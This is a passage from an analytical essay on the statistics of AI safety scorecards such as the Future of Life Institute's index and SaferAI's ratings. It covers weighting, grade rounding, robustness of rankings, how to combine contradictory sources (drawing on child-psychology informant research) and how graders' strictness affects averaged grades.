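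Paruolo and colleagues point out that effective weights can be negative, which makes them awkward to read as shares, and that they assume linear relationships. They prefer what they call the main effect, the average fraction by which the variance of the overall score would shrink if one component were held fixed. When the component and the overall score are linearly related, the main effect equals their squared correlation.

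The main effect and the effective weight can disagree. Under the linear version of the main effect, existential safety scores 0.90 and current harms only 0.67, because the three companies that avoided an F for existential safety are also the top three overall. The existential safety grades alone therefore predict much of the ranking, but they don't necessarily cause it. The effective weight is more useful for identifying which domains separate the companies.

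Paruolo and colleagues found large mismatches between nominal weights and actual influence in well-known rankings. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but accounted for 9% of the six indicators' combined main effects. In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators had the same nominal weight, but holding one constant would have reduced the variance of the index by about two thirds, and holding the other constant would have reduced it by about a tenth.

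In the 2009 Human Development Index, by contrast, the nominal weights ranged from 11 to 33%, but the four indicators were so closely correlated that all of them mattered about equally. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

Choosing different weights cannot always fix such a mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the nominal weights that would give the components of each index their declared importance. In four of the five indices they tried this on, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so a company or country would lose points for doing better on that component. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index.

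### Changing the scale

Another response is to rescale the scores before averaging them. The Shanghai ranking of universities, for example, gives the best institution on each indicator 100 points and scores the others relative to it. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Standardization subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that every domain has the same spread.

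Rescaling the scores changes the weights of the dimensions. If SaferAI's researchers divided the scores in each dimension by the highest one, as the Shanghai ranking does, Anthropic would average 0.89 and OpenAI 0.91. OpenAI would also be first under min-max scaling, by 0.90 to 0.86. Dividing by the highest score produces the same order as keeping the original percentages and weighting risk identification at 28%, risk analysis at 32%, risk treatment at 22% and governance at 18%. The governance weight is just below the 19% at which the two companies tie.

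Whether rescaling is an improvement depends on what the percentages mean. SaferAI intends 50% to describe the same degree of completeness everywhere, and if it does, one point of governance should count as much as one point of risk analysis. But risk analysis scores may be low because the field lacks mature methods. In that case, a seven-point lead there could be a bigger achievement than a seven-point lead on governance, and rescaling would be fairer.

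When the scale depends on the companies in the sample, a company's score can change because a competitor improved or a new company joined. Paruolo and colleagues note that standardized scores are hard to compare between editions for this reason. FLI's fixed grading scale avoids this problem, which is useful for an index that tries to track each company over time.

### Where one grade ends and the next begins

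Letter grades add one more step, dividing a continuous score into bands. FLI appears to round down, so a company with 2.30 gets a C+ and one with 2.29 gets a C.

Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C because a C begins at 2.0. Anyone who compared only the letters would conclude that OpenAI had got worse and Google DeepMind had not.

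OpenAI's small overall change also hides larger changes in both directions. Between the two editions by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's grade fell from B to C+ for risk assessment, from C+ to C for governance and from B to B- for information sharing. It rose from C- to C for current harms and from D to D+ for existential safety. OpenAI missed an overall C+ by 0.02. Assuming four reviewers graded each domain, it would have kept its C+ if two of them had each raised one grade by a single step. The panel also changed slightly between the editions.

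The scores in the winter edition support the view that FLI rounds down. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98 and received a D-, although a D is worth 1.0. DeepSeek scored 1.02 and received a D, as did xAI with 1.17.

Rounding to the nearest grade would be just as easy to justify, and it would change six of the nine overall grades in the 2026 index:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Rounded to the nearest grade |
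|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Two of FLI's main findings depend on this choice. FLI reports that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. It offers the three failures as evidence that inadequate safety is a global problem. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. The underlying scores would still support FLI's broader point, since xAI and DeepSeek are far below the leaders.

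The web version of the index adds some confusion because the Future of Life Institute describes its scale there without pluses or minuses, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. If scores were rounded down to that scale, the top three companies would all get a C, Meta a D and the other five an F.

The bands also differ in width. An F covers scores from 0 up to 0.7, where a D- begins, while most other grades cover a range of 0.3 or 0.4 points. This explains why Z.ai ranks 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud in the 2026 index, even though Alibaba Cloud's printed grades match or beat Z.ai's in every domain, including a D- for governance against Z.ai's F. The result is possible only because Z.ai scored higher in other domains where both companies got the same letter. If FLI rounds down, Z.ai's three Fs must together be worth almost a full grade point.

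Changes in rank can mislead too. FLI lists Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place among its main findings. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but the two companies that had been directly above it, xAI and Z.ai, fell to 0.65 and 0.88. Meta would have come fourth even if its score had not changed.

### Testing whether a ranking survives

Statisticians have a standard way to test how much a ranking depends on choices like these. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats this test as part of building any index. The index's makers list the choices they could reasonably have made differently and the alternatives for each. A computer then picks a combination at random, recalculates the ranking, and repeats this many times. This gives each company a range of ranks instead of a single rank.

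Michaela Saisana and other researchers have applied this method to university rankings. Paruolo and colleagues write that the analysis can vary the weights, the aggregation rule and the treatment of missing values, and can include or exclude individual indicators. They compare it to a stress test of the index.

A much smaller version can be done by hand for SaferAI's ratings. The table below gives each company's range of ranks over seven calculations: one with equal weights, four that each give one dimension twice the weight of the others (40% against 20%), one with the geometric mean, and one that divides the scores in each dimension by the highest score in that dimension.

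| Company | Rank with equal weights | Range over seven calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4–5 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4–7 |
| Microsoft | 6 (tied) | 5–8 |
| Amazon | 6 (tied) | 6–7 |
| xAI | 8 | 6–9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8–9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10–11 |
| Naver | 11 | 10–11 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 |

OpenAI comes first in four of the seven calculations and Anthropic in three. Google DeepMind is fourth when risk treatment counts double but seventh, behind Microsoft and Amazon, when governance counts double. OpenAI and Anthropic always take the top two places, G42 is always third, and Magic, Naver and Cohere are always the bottom three.

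One can also calculate what share of all possible weights favors each company. If every set of four weights that adds up to 100% is equally likely, Anthropic beats OpenAI in 57% of cases and Meta beats Google DeepMind in 70%. These percentages depend on treating extreme weights as just as likely as moderate ones. Drawing only weights close to 25% would raise both, because the published order holds when all four weights are 25%. Anyone who publishes such a percentage in a scorecard should therefore explain how they drew the weights.

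Dominance is a stricter test that requires no assumptions about weights. One company dominates another if it scores at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. Its overall score then cannot be lower than the other company's under any set of weights, a geometric mean or a minimum, because raising a domain score never lowers the overall score under these rules.

In SaferAI's ratings, dominance settles the order of 33 of the 66 possible pairs of companies. Anthropic dominates every company except OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI dominates every company except Anthropic and G42. The exceptions for Meta and G42 matter little in practice, because either would need very uneven weights to move ahead. If the remaining weight were shared equally, G42 would pass OpenAI only if governance counted for more than 81%, and Meta would pass Anthropic only if risk analysis counted for more than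 76%. Four of the 33 results rely on ties between rounded scores, so more precise scores could overturn them.

FLI's ranking is more robust at the top. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than each of the other six companies in all six domains. No choice of weights could therefore move any of those other companies into the top three, whatever the exact scores behind the letter grades.

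The order within the top three is nearly as firm. In the winter edition, Anthropic had the best score in every domain, so it would have come first with any weights. OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but by less than 0.4 points, since both companies have a C+ there. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment carried more than half of the total weight. Similarly, Google DeepMind would overtake OpenAI only if a single domain carried more than half of the weight.

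The missing decimals make the lower ranks hard to test. If a reader who cares only about catastrophic risks drops current harms from the average, xAI could rise from seventh place to fifth or stay where it is. The result depends on the exact scores behind xAI's F in current harms, which could be anything from 0 to just under 0.7, and behind Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's C-. FLI could settle the matter by publishing its domain scores as numbers, without revealing any individual reviewer's grades.

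### Whether to publish an overall number

Some critics think scorecards should not publish these numbers at all. The dispute came up when Zach Stein-Perlman launched a new version of AI Lab Watch in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers, since its presentation seemed to focus on the scores. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean.

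Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He thought they conveyed a lot of real information, which more cautious designs would lose, and he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. A commenter called habryka, who had helped design the site, added that without numbers, readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that the scores helped them find the interesting parts, such as categories in which companies differed widely or did especially well or badly.

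This is a good defense of scoring individual categories, but it is less convincing for the overall figure. The researchers can answer Lindström's question for a single SaferAI criterion because they define what 50% means, but not for an overall score of 34%, which two companies could reach with quite different frameworks. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) warn that the choice of weights could be challenged politically, and recommend using composite indicators together with the indicators beneath them. Readers can do this with all four scorecards, which publish at least their domain results.

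Leaving out the overall number would not stop people from ranking the companies. When Fortune (2025) covered FLI's winter edition, it gave the top three companies' grades as C+ or C and listed the other five in order, from xAI to Alibaba. Those five companies' scores spanned only 0.19 points, and four of them had the same letter grade. If FLI had published only the domain grades, journalists could still have averaged them, but with less precise data and no explanation of the weights.

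A better solution is for raters to keep the overall score, publish a range of ranks beside it, and list companies as tied when reasonable changes to the weights would reverse their order. SaferAI would then place Anthropic and OpenAI joint first, while FLI could still rank Anthropic ahead of OpenAI but would have to list Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as tied.

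## Combining sources that contradict each other

Before graders apply any weights, they have to decide what the evidence about a company shows, and their sources often contradict each other. A company may describe its testing as thorough while a former employee describes a rushed release. Both are informants, meaning sources of information about a company, as are outside testers, journalists and benchmarks. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, because parents, teachers and children often describe the same child differently.

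### Three accounts of the same child

In 1987, Thomas Achenbach, Stephanie McConaughy and Catherine Howell pooled 119 studies, published between 1960 and 1986, that compared different informants' reports of children's emotional and behavioural problems. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 if two informants' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.28, according to *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* (De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022). At that correlation, one informant's scores account for only about 8% of the variation in another's. *The validity, reliability and normative scores*, a study of a behaviour questionnaire in China, lists the 1987 averages by pair: 0.27 for parents and teachers, 0.25 for parents and children, and 0.20 for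 teachers and children.

The psychologist Andres De Los Reyes summarises the other main findings in *Strategic objectives for improving understanding of informant discrepancies in developmental psychopathology research*. Informants agreed more when they saw the child in the same setting, when the child was younger, and when the problem was easy to observe, such as aggression rather than anxiety. Achenbach and his co-authors concluded that there was "no royal road or preeminent gold standard" and that different situations need different informants.

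A second meta-analysis, which De Los Reyes led in 2015, covered 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014 and found the same average as the first, 0.28. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* (Giannakopoulos and Prassou, 2026) found similar averages for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Parents and other caregivers agreed with adolescents at 0.33 on inattention and 0.32 on hyperactivity. But the results varied so much between studies that a new study of inattention could plausibly find anything from −0.07 to 0.64.

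### The "or" rule and the "and" rule

When informants disagree, researchers need a rule for combining their reports. *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) describes two common ones. Under the "or" rule, a behaviour counts as present if at least one informant reports it. Under the "and" rule, at least two informants, or all of them, must report it. Researchers can also average the ratings, hoping that the informants' errors cancel out.

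The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of informant. *Differential utility of teacher and parent–teacher combined information* (Garcia-Rosales, Vitoratou and colleagues, 2020) compared the rules on 1,383 children, most of whom already had an ADHD diagnosis. Parent interviews and teacher questionnaires covered nine symptoms of inattention and nine of hyperactivity. A child met the threshold for either type with six of its nine symptoms.

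| Who had to report a symptom | Met the inattention threshold | Met the hyperactivity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 75% | 71% |
| Teachers | 53% | 38% |
| Either ("or") | 91% | 84% |
| Both ("and") | 30% | 23% |

Garcia-Rosales and colleagues applied the rules to each symptom and then counted the symptoms. Under "or", a child could meet the threshold with three symptoms reported by the parents and three different ones reported by the teacher, although neither informant alone reported enough. Under "and", a child could fall short even if each informant reported six symptoms, because the two lists might share only three. Similarly, a scorecard that combines sources on each indicator can give a different result from one that combines each source's judgment of the whole domain.

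Garcia-Rosales and colleagues found the "or" rule more sensitive to mild cases and the "and" rule a better guide to severity. They did not judge either rule better overall.

The "or" rule also collects false alarms as sources accumulate. In *Multi-method ADHD diagnostics in children*, a parents' questionnaire identified 47 of 56 children with ADHD, and adding questionnaires for teachers and the children themselves raised the number to 55. Computer tests of attention then caught no further cases. By the end, the number of children wrongly identified had grown from 17 to 58. (The study calls its method an "and" algorithm, but catching more cases at the price of more false alarms is how an "or" rule behaves.)

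### How one unreliable source affects each rule

Take three independent informants who each catch a real problem 60% of the time and correctly clear a sound company 90% of the time. The problem might be that a company releases models before it finishes testing them. The "or" rule misses a real problem only if all three informants miss it, and it clears a sound company only if all three do:

- catches: 1 − 0.4³ = 94%
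- clears: 0.9³ = 73%

The "and" rule, in its strict form, requires all three to report the problem:

- catches: 0.6³ = 22%
- clears: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

A majority vote requires two of the three:

- catches: 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%
- clears: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%

Suppose one of the three informants is the company itself and always reports that all is well, or one accuses every company, as a rival or determined opponent might. The other two are as reliable as before.

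| Rule | Three reliable informants | Company always denies | One informant always accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | catches 94%, clears 73% | catches 84%, clears 81% | catches 100%, clears 0% |
| "And" | catches 22%, clears 99.9% | catches 0%, clears 100% | catches 36%, clears 99% |
| Majority | catches 65%, clears 97% | catches 36%, clears 99% | catches 84%, clears 81% |

A company that always denies problems makes the "and" rule useless, and an informant who always reports them makes the "or" rule useless. A majority vote among three informants still works in both cases, but less well. If the company always denies, a problem counts only when both other informants report it, which amounts to an "and" rule for those two. If one informant always accuses, a report from either of the others is enough, as under an "or" rule.

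Denial can also change a ranking. Suppose two companies have ten real problems each. The first reports on itself as reliably as an outsider would, and the second denies everything. A majority vote would catch 6.5 of the first company's problems on average, but only 3.6 of the second's. The second company would need 18 problems for the vote to catch as many as it does at the first, compared with about 11 under the "or" rule. A scorecard that counts the company as one voter among several therefore rewards denial, much more so under a majority vote than under "or".

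The "or" rule also wrongly accuses more companies than a majority vote does. If 20 companies out of 100 have the problem and every company denies it, "or" misses about 3 of the 20 and wrongly accuses 15 of the other 80. A majority vote misses about 13 and wrongly accuses 1. "Or" is then the better rule if missing a real problem is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false accusation. With three reliable informants, missing a problem would have to be about 3.4 times as bad for "or" to be the better rule.

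A grader who knows a source's error rates can do better than any of these rules by calculating how much each report changes the odds of a problem. An accusation from either of the two reliable informants is six times as likely when the problem is real (60%) as when it isn't (10%), so it multiplies the odds by 6. A clearance multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If a fifth of companies have the problem, the starting odds are 0.25. Two accusations then raise the probability of a problem to 90%, two clearances lower it to 5%, and one of each leaves it at 40%. That last case is uncertain, but the "or" rule would record a problem and the "and" rule would record none.

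By the same reasoning, a denial from a company that always denies problems should not change a grader's estimate. An admission is much stronger evidence. If a company admits to 10% of its real problems and wrongly confesses to 1% of imaginary ones, an admission multiplies the odds that a problem is real by 10, while a denial multiplies them by 0.91. Graders should therefore take an admission more seriously than an outsider's accusation, and largely ignore a denial. But this gives companies a reason to stop admitting problems, unless graders work equally hard to find the ones their rivals conceal.

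### Averages, medians and shared errors

When informants give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the usual choice is between the mean and the median, which is the middle score. If two outsiders give a company 35 and 45 points out of 100 and the company gives itself 90, the mean is 57 and the median is 45. A competitor that gets 50 from all three of its informants would rank below this company on the mean but above it on the median.

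The median of three scores limits the damage from one extreme source, because raising the highest score further doesn't change the middle one, while the mean rises by a third of any exaggeration. But the median is less precise if all three sources are honest. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, its variance is about 35% larger than that of the mean. The median also fails if most of the sources share the same bias. If a tester on the company's payroll gave 85 points, the company 90 and one outsider 35, the median would be 85 and the mean 70.

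Adding more sources helps less if their errors are correlated. Suppose n sources are equally reliable, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean is:

variance of the mean = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the sources' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and averaging ten sources cuts the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.5, ten sources reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones would, and no number of sources can reduce it more than two independent ones would. In general, the limit is 1/ρ independent sources.

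The ρ in this formula describes errors, so graders cannot infer it from how often sources agree. Two informants may agree because both are right or because the same thing has misled them. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a study of children with a forearm condition, found a correlation of 0.80 between parents' and children's reports of total symptoms, far above the usual level. It notes that this agreement does not make either report accurate, because the same family circumstances could have shaped both.

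Reports about AI companies often share an origin. A company's announcement, the test report behind it and ten news stories that quote the announcement contain at most one source's knowledge, so counting them separately gives that source extra votes. An outside tester who relies on the company's results will also tend to repeat its mistakes. In the example with three informants, if the tester only repeated the company's denials, a majority vote would never find a problem, while the "or" rule would still catch 60% of them.

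In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator, so that reviewers could consider the evaluator's independence separately from the amount of testing. FLI also prefers companies' own documents to secondary reporting where it can get them. This reduces double counting but doesn't correct errors in those documents.

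### Choosing sources that differ in known ways

Helena Kraemer and other researchers proposed in 2003 that psychologists should choose informants who differ in planned ways. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, compare this to satellite navigation, in which satellites can locate a target accurately only from different, well-chosen positions. Informants differ in context, such as home or school, and in perspective, such as the child's own view or someone else's.

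The method needs at least c + p − 1 informants for c contexts and p perspectives, so two of each require three informants. These must include a pair who share a context but differ in perspective, and a pair who share a perspective but differ in context. A child, a mother and a teacher meet this requirement, but a mother, a father and a teacher do not, because all three describe the child from an observer's perspective.

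A similar grid works for AI companies:

| Perspective | What happens inside the company | How released products behave |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own | Test reports, safety frameworks, survey answers | Reports on misuse it has stopped |
| An outsider's | Testers with access before release | Benchmarks, lawsuits, journalists' investigations |

Suppose a company's report on its internal tests is reassuring, but a journalist's investigation of the released product is alarming. The two accounts come from different evaluators and cover different settings, so a grader cannot tell whether the company is too generous to itself or the product behaves differently in public. Results from an outsider who tested the model before release would help the grader decide. If they matched the company's, the conflict would probably come from a difference between the tests and real use, but if they supported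 the journalist's findings, the company's report would look doubtful.

Even an honest company may be unable to report how its system was used. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the system's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic can describe its own rules, but a grader needs a source closer to the event to find out what happened.

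Kraemer's method also includes principal component analysis, a statistical step that finds combinations of reports that explain most of the variation. It is meant to separate what all the informants see from the effects of context and perspective. Charamut and colleagues tested the method on 134 adolescents, using reports from the adolescents, their parents, and strangers who watched videos of them talking to research staff posing as unfamiliar peers. The three components were reliable and related in different ways to independent measures. FLI's index covers only nine companies, far too few for such an analysis, but its makers could still use the grid to choose sources.

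### When disagreement is information

Psychologists often ask several informants because each sees something different, and then combine the answers in a way that treats every difference as a mistake. De Los Reyes and colleagues called this inconsistency the "Grand Discrepancy" in their 2013 review. They proposed the Operations Triad Model to deal with it. The model distinguishes three situations:

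- Converging operations: the informants' reports lead to the same conclusion.
- Diverging operations: the reports differ because the behaviour itself differs, for example between home and school.
- Compensating operations: the reports differ because of the method, such as a poor questionnaire or a biased informant.

Averaging makes sense in the last case if the errors are likely to cancel, but it loses information in the second. A child who is disruptive only at home could get the same average as one who is mildly disruptive everywhere, even though they need different help.

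Researchers need evidence that does not come from the informants to distinguish diverging operations from compensating operations. In one test, trained raters watched how children behaved with a parent and with other adults. Charamut and colleagues report that if a parent described a child as disruptive and the teacher did not, the child was likely to misbehave with the parent but not with the other adults, so both informants had been right about what they saw.

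The main rival explanation is bias. For example, depressed parents may notice and remember more bad behaviour. In 2013, De Los Reyes found that informants' moods explain very little of the disagreement, but conceded that convincing evidence that the disagreement is meaningful was still lacking. By 2022, De Los Reyes and colleagues thought that most of the evidence from research on young people's mental health supported the view that disagreements are meaningful, though they accepted that some still come from bias. De Los Reyes helped to create the model, so this is not a neutral verdict. Garcia-Rosales and colleagues took a more mixed view of ADHD. They thought that children probably behave differently at home and at school, and that parents and teachers also understand the symptoms differently.

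When two sources for a scorecard disagree, the grader should check whether they describe the same thing. If a company reports that a model cannot help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and an outside tester gets the same model to do it, at least one of them is wrong. The grader should then look at how each of them tested the model, because an average of the two results would not mean much. Findings about different situations can both be true. For example, a chatbot may refuse dangerous requests on a benchmark and still encourage self-harm in a long private conversation. One of FLI's reviewers described the mostly benchmark-based evidence on current harms as "not a fully representative assessment", and FLI treats benchmark performance as a floor.

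### Stated policy against observed conduct

A company's behaviour can also differ from its written policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, yet Meta enforces its non-disparagement agreement. Both findings can be true, because Meta can have a reasonable policy and still discourage criticism.

Three of the four indicators in FLI's governance domain concern whistleblowing. Two of these mainly assess documents, covering the transparency and quality of the company's policy, and the third covers its culture and track record. Simply averaging the three grades could hide a poor record. A company with a B on both policy indicators and an F on the third would average a C, the same as a company with a C on all three. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would have good reason to prefer the second company.

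FLI's reviewers could avoid this by giving Meta's conduct more weight than its policy, although FLI's rules did not require them to. They gave Meta a D+ for governance.

FLI partly separates what companies promise from what they do. Its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, while its safety frameworks domain covers what they have published. FLI also reports that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". But FLI cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, so it effectively relies on the company alone for information about practices that outsiders can't see.

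A company can also fall short of a promise by leaving something out. xAI signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which call for public transparency about how companies carry out their safety measures. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model and its safety testing, and did not publish one until August. A scorecard that gave credit for the signature alone would not have reflected this delay.

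In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) judged companies only by their own public documents, excluding leaks, media reports and outside analysis. They turned eight commitments that companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scored 16 companies on them. A company got a point for each indicator if its documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

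Wang and colleagues argue that scoring companies only on what they publish is fairer, because every company then controls its own score. The rule also prevents a company from losing points because journalists pay it more attention. But that control also makes a company an unreliable source about itself. For example, a leaked complaint from a trust and safety team could not have changed a company's score on the indicator for whether it empowers such teams. The scores are better evidence of what companies can document than of whether they kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way for the public to verify them.

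Letting observed conduct override stated policy biases rankings against companies that attract far more scrutiny than others. If each outside informant independently has a 10% chance of wrongly accusing a sound company, the "or" rule will wrongly mark down 19% of sound companies with two informants and 41% of those with five. Graders can reduce this bias by requiring strong evidence, such as a court filing or a signed agreement, and by ignoring how many people repeat an accusation.

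Scorecards could reasonably give limited credit for an untested policy, and base the score on conduct where well-documented conduct contradicts the policy. They could also publish separate scores for policy and conduct, so that readers could tell a company that promises little from one that breaks its promises.

### Where the analogy fails

Graders should suspect bias in a company's favourable account of itself more readily than psychologists do in a parent's account. The finding that disagreement often contains useful information comes from studies of people who have much less reason to adapt their answers to the method used to combine them. Parents do not usually compete with other parents for a rank, and families rarely know or care how a researcher will combine their answers. AI companies can read a scorecard's method and adapt their policies, survey answers and announcements to it. Parents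 can still have motives of their own, and De Los Reyes notes that some are unwilling to report disruptive behaviour that teachers report, and that their own parenting may contribute to the problems they describe.

Companies also have power over the other informants, whereas a teacher can normally give a view of a child without the parents' permission. Companies decide which outside testers get early access, and they can bind staff with non-disparagement agreements. Sources that seem independent may therefore lean the same way, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

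Another difference is that parents and teachers typically answer matching questionnaires, so researchers can compare their answers item by item. A safety framework, a lawsuit and a benchmark address different questions, so an apparent contradiction between them may not be a real one.

Psychologists can check what informants say by observing many children directly, but scorecard makers cover few companies and seldom see inside them. Nobody has measured how often companies, staff, testers and journalists are right about AI safety, so the 60% and 90% in the example above are assumptions. Scorecard makers could start collecting such figures by recording each source's claims and checking them against later court documents, audits or disclosures.

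## Averaging the judgments of graders

Two reviewers can read the same evidence about a company, agree on the facts and still give different grades. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages its reviewers' grades, which evens out some of these differences but also hides them.

### Why graders disagree

Some graders are stricter than others, which medical educators call the hawk-dove effect. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured it in a British clinical examination for doctors, using 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Two examiners watched each candidate at each task and marked separately, so a consistent gap between their marks had to come from the examiners. Differences in strictness accounted for 12% of the systematic variation in marks, and differences between candidates accounted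 for 87%.

*Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of a communication skills exam in which differences in graders' strictness accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, over four times as much as the students' ability.

Another cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression, or a strong performance in one area, influences a grader's judgment of everything else. According to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, this makes ratings of different qualities inappropriately similar. A company with a good reputation for safety could therefore get a higher grade in every domain, and averaging will not remove the effect if most graders share the impression.

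FLI's published grades fit this pattern but don't prove it. Across the nine companies in the 2026 index, the average correlation between two domains is about 0.85, compared with 0.60 for SaferAI's four dimensions. Current harms, where reviewers could use benchmark results, correlates least with the other FLI domains. However, a company that takes safety seriously may really do better in every domain, and FLI covers companies with no safety framework, which widens the gaps between companies. Only each reviewer's individual grades could show whether a reviewer who favoured a company in one domain also favoured it in the rest.

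Graders can also agree on every indicator but weight the indicators differently. Suppose they agree that a company deserves a B (3.0) for its research on existential safety and an F (0) for its strategy. A grader who gives research three quarters of the weight gives the company 2.25, and one who gives research a quarter of the weight gives it 0.75. The average is 1.5, the same grade a single grader with equal weights would give. Averaging the grades also averages the graders' private weights, so a change in the panel can change the weights without any announcement.

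Comments quoted by the Future of Life Institute suggest that its reviewers differ in this way. One argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer who thinks this would presumably give less credit for such research than a colleague who found it promising. Reviewers can also weight the same activity differently from one company to another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all pursued defence partnerships, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

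### Separating severity from quality

The many-facet Rasch model is a standard way to estimate how strict each grader is. In the form that McManus and colleagues used, with companies in place of candidates, it is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = C − T − M − E

Here P is the probability that a company gets the higher of two neighbouring grades rather than the lower. C is the company's quality, T the difficulty of the domain, M the difficulty of the step between the two grades, and E the grader's severity. A computer estimates all of these together from the full set of grades.

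Plain subtraction is enough to show the idea. Suppose three reviewers grade two companies, but the strict one skips Company B:

| | Lenient reviewer | Middle reviewer | Strict reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Company B | 2.7 | 1.7 | no grade | 2.2 |

Company B has a higher average than Company A (2.2 versus 2.0) only because the strict reviewer did not grade Company B. The other two reviewers gave Company A an average of 2.5, half a point above the full panel's average. Subtracting that half point from Company B's average leaves 1.7, which puts Company A ahead.

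If all three reviewers grade both companies, the ranking needs no correction for severity. If the strict reviewer is equally strict with both, he or she would give B a 0.7, and the averages would be 2.0 for A and 1.7 for B. But if the strict reviewer makes an exception for B and gives it a 2.3, B's average rises to 2.23 and it overtakes A.

Generalizability theory, the other standard method, distinguishes general strictness from such exceptions by splitting the variation in grades into parts. When n graders all grade every company, the error variances are:

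error in a company's grade = (σ²_g + σ²_cg) / n

error in its position relative to others = σ²_cg / n

The first term, σ²_g, is the variance in the graders' strictness. The second, σ²_cg, is the variance from particular graders being unusually generous or harsh to particular companies, plus random error. *Modeling unit non-response and validity of online teaching evaluation in higher education* applies the same principle to lecturers, counting only the interactions between lecturers and other factors as error when the purpose is to compare lecturers.

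Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analysed ratings of 299 students, each by three raters on two occasions. The raters accounted for 59% of the variance and the students for only 23%. These figures imply a reliability of 0.24 for one rating, 0.49 for the average of three raters and 0.69 for the average of seven. Seven ratings by the same person would reach only 0.29, so adding graders improves a scorecard's reliability much more than asking the same ones again.

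The halo effect also makes an average less precise, because errors that repeat across domains do not cancel. Suppose seven reviewers grade all six domains, and each typically misjudges a company by half a grade point, apart from any general strictness or leniency. If a reviewer's errors are unrelated from one domain to the next, the standard error of the gap between two companies' overall scores is about 0.11. If each reviewer makes the same error about a company in every domain, the standard error is 0.27, as large as OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind.

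### What one reviewer can change at FLI

Eight reviewers graded the winter 2025 edition, and seven graded the summer 2026 edition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel, and Robert Trager joined. The Future of Life Institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include machine learning professors such as Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, governance researchers such as Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode.

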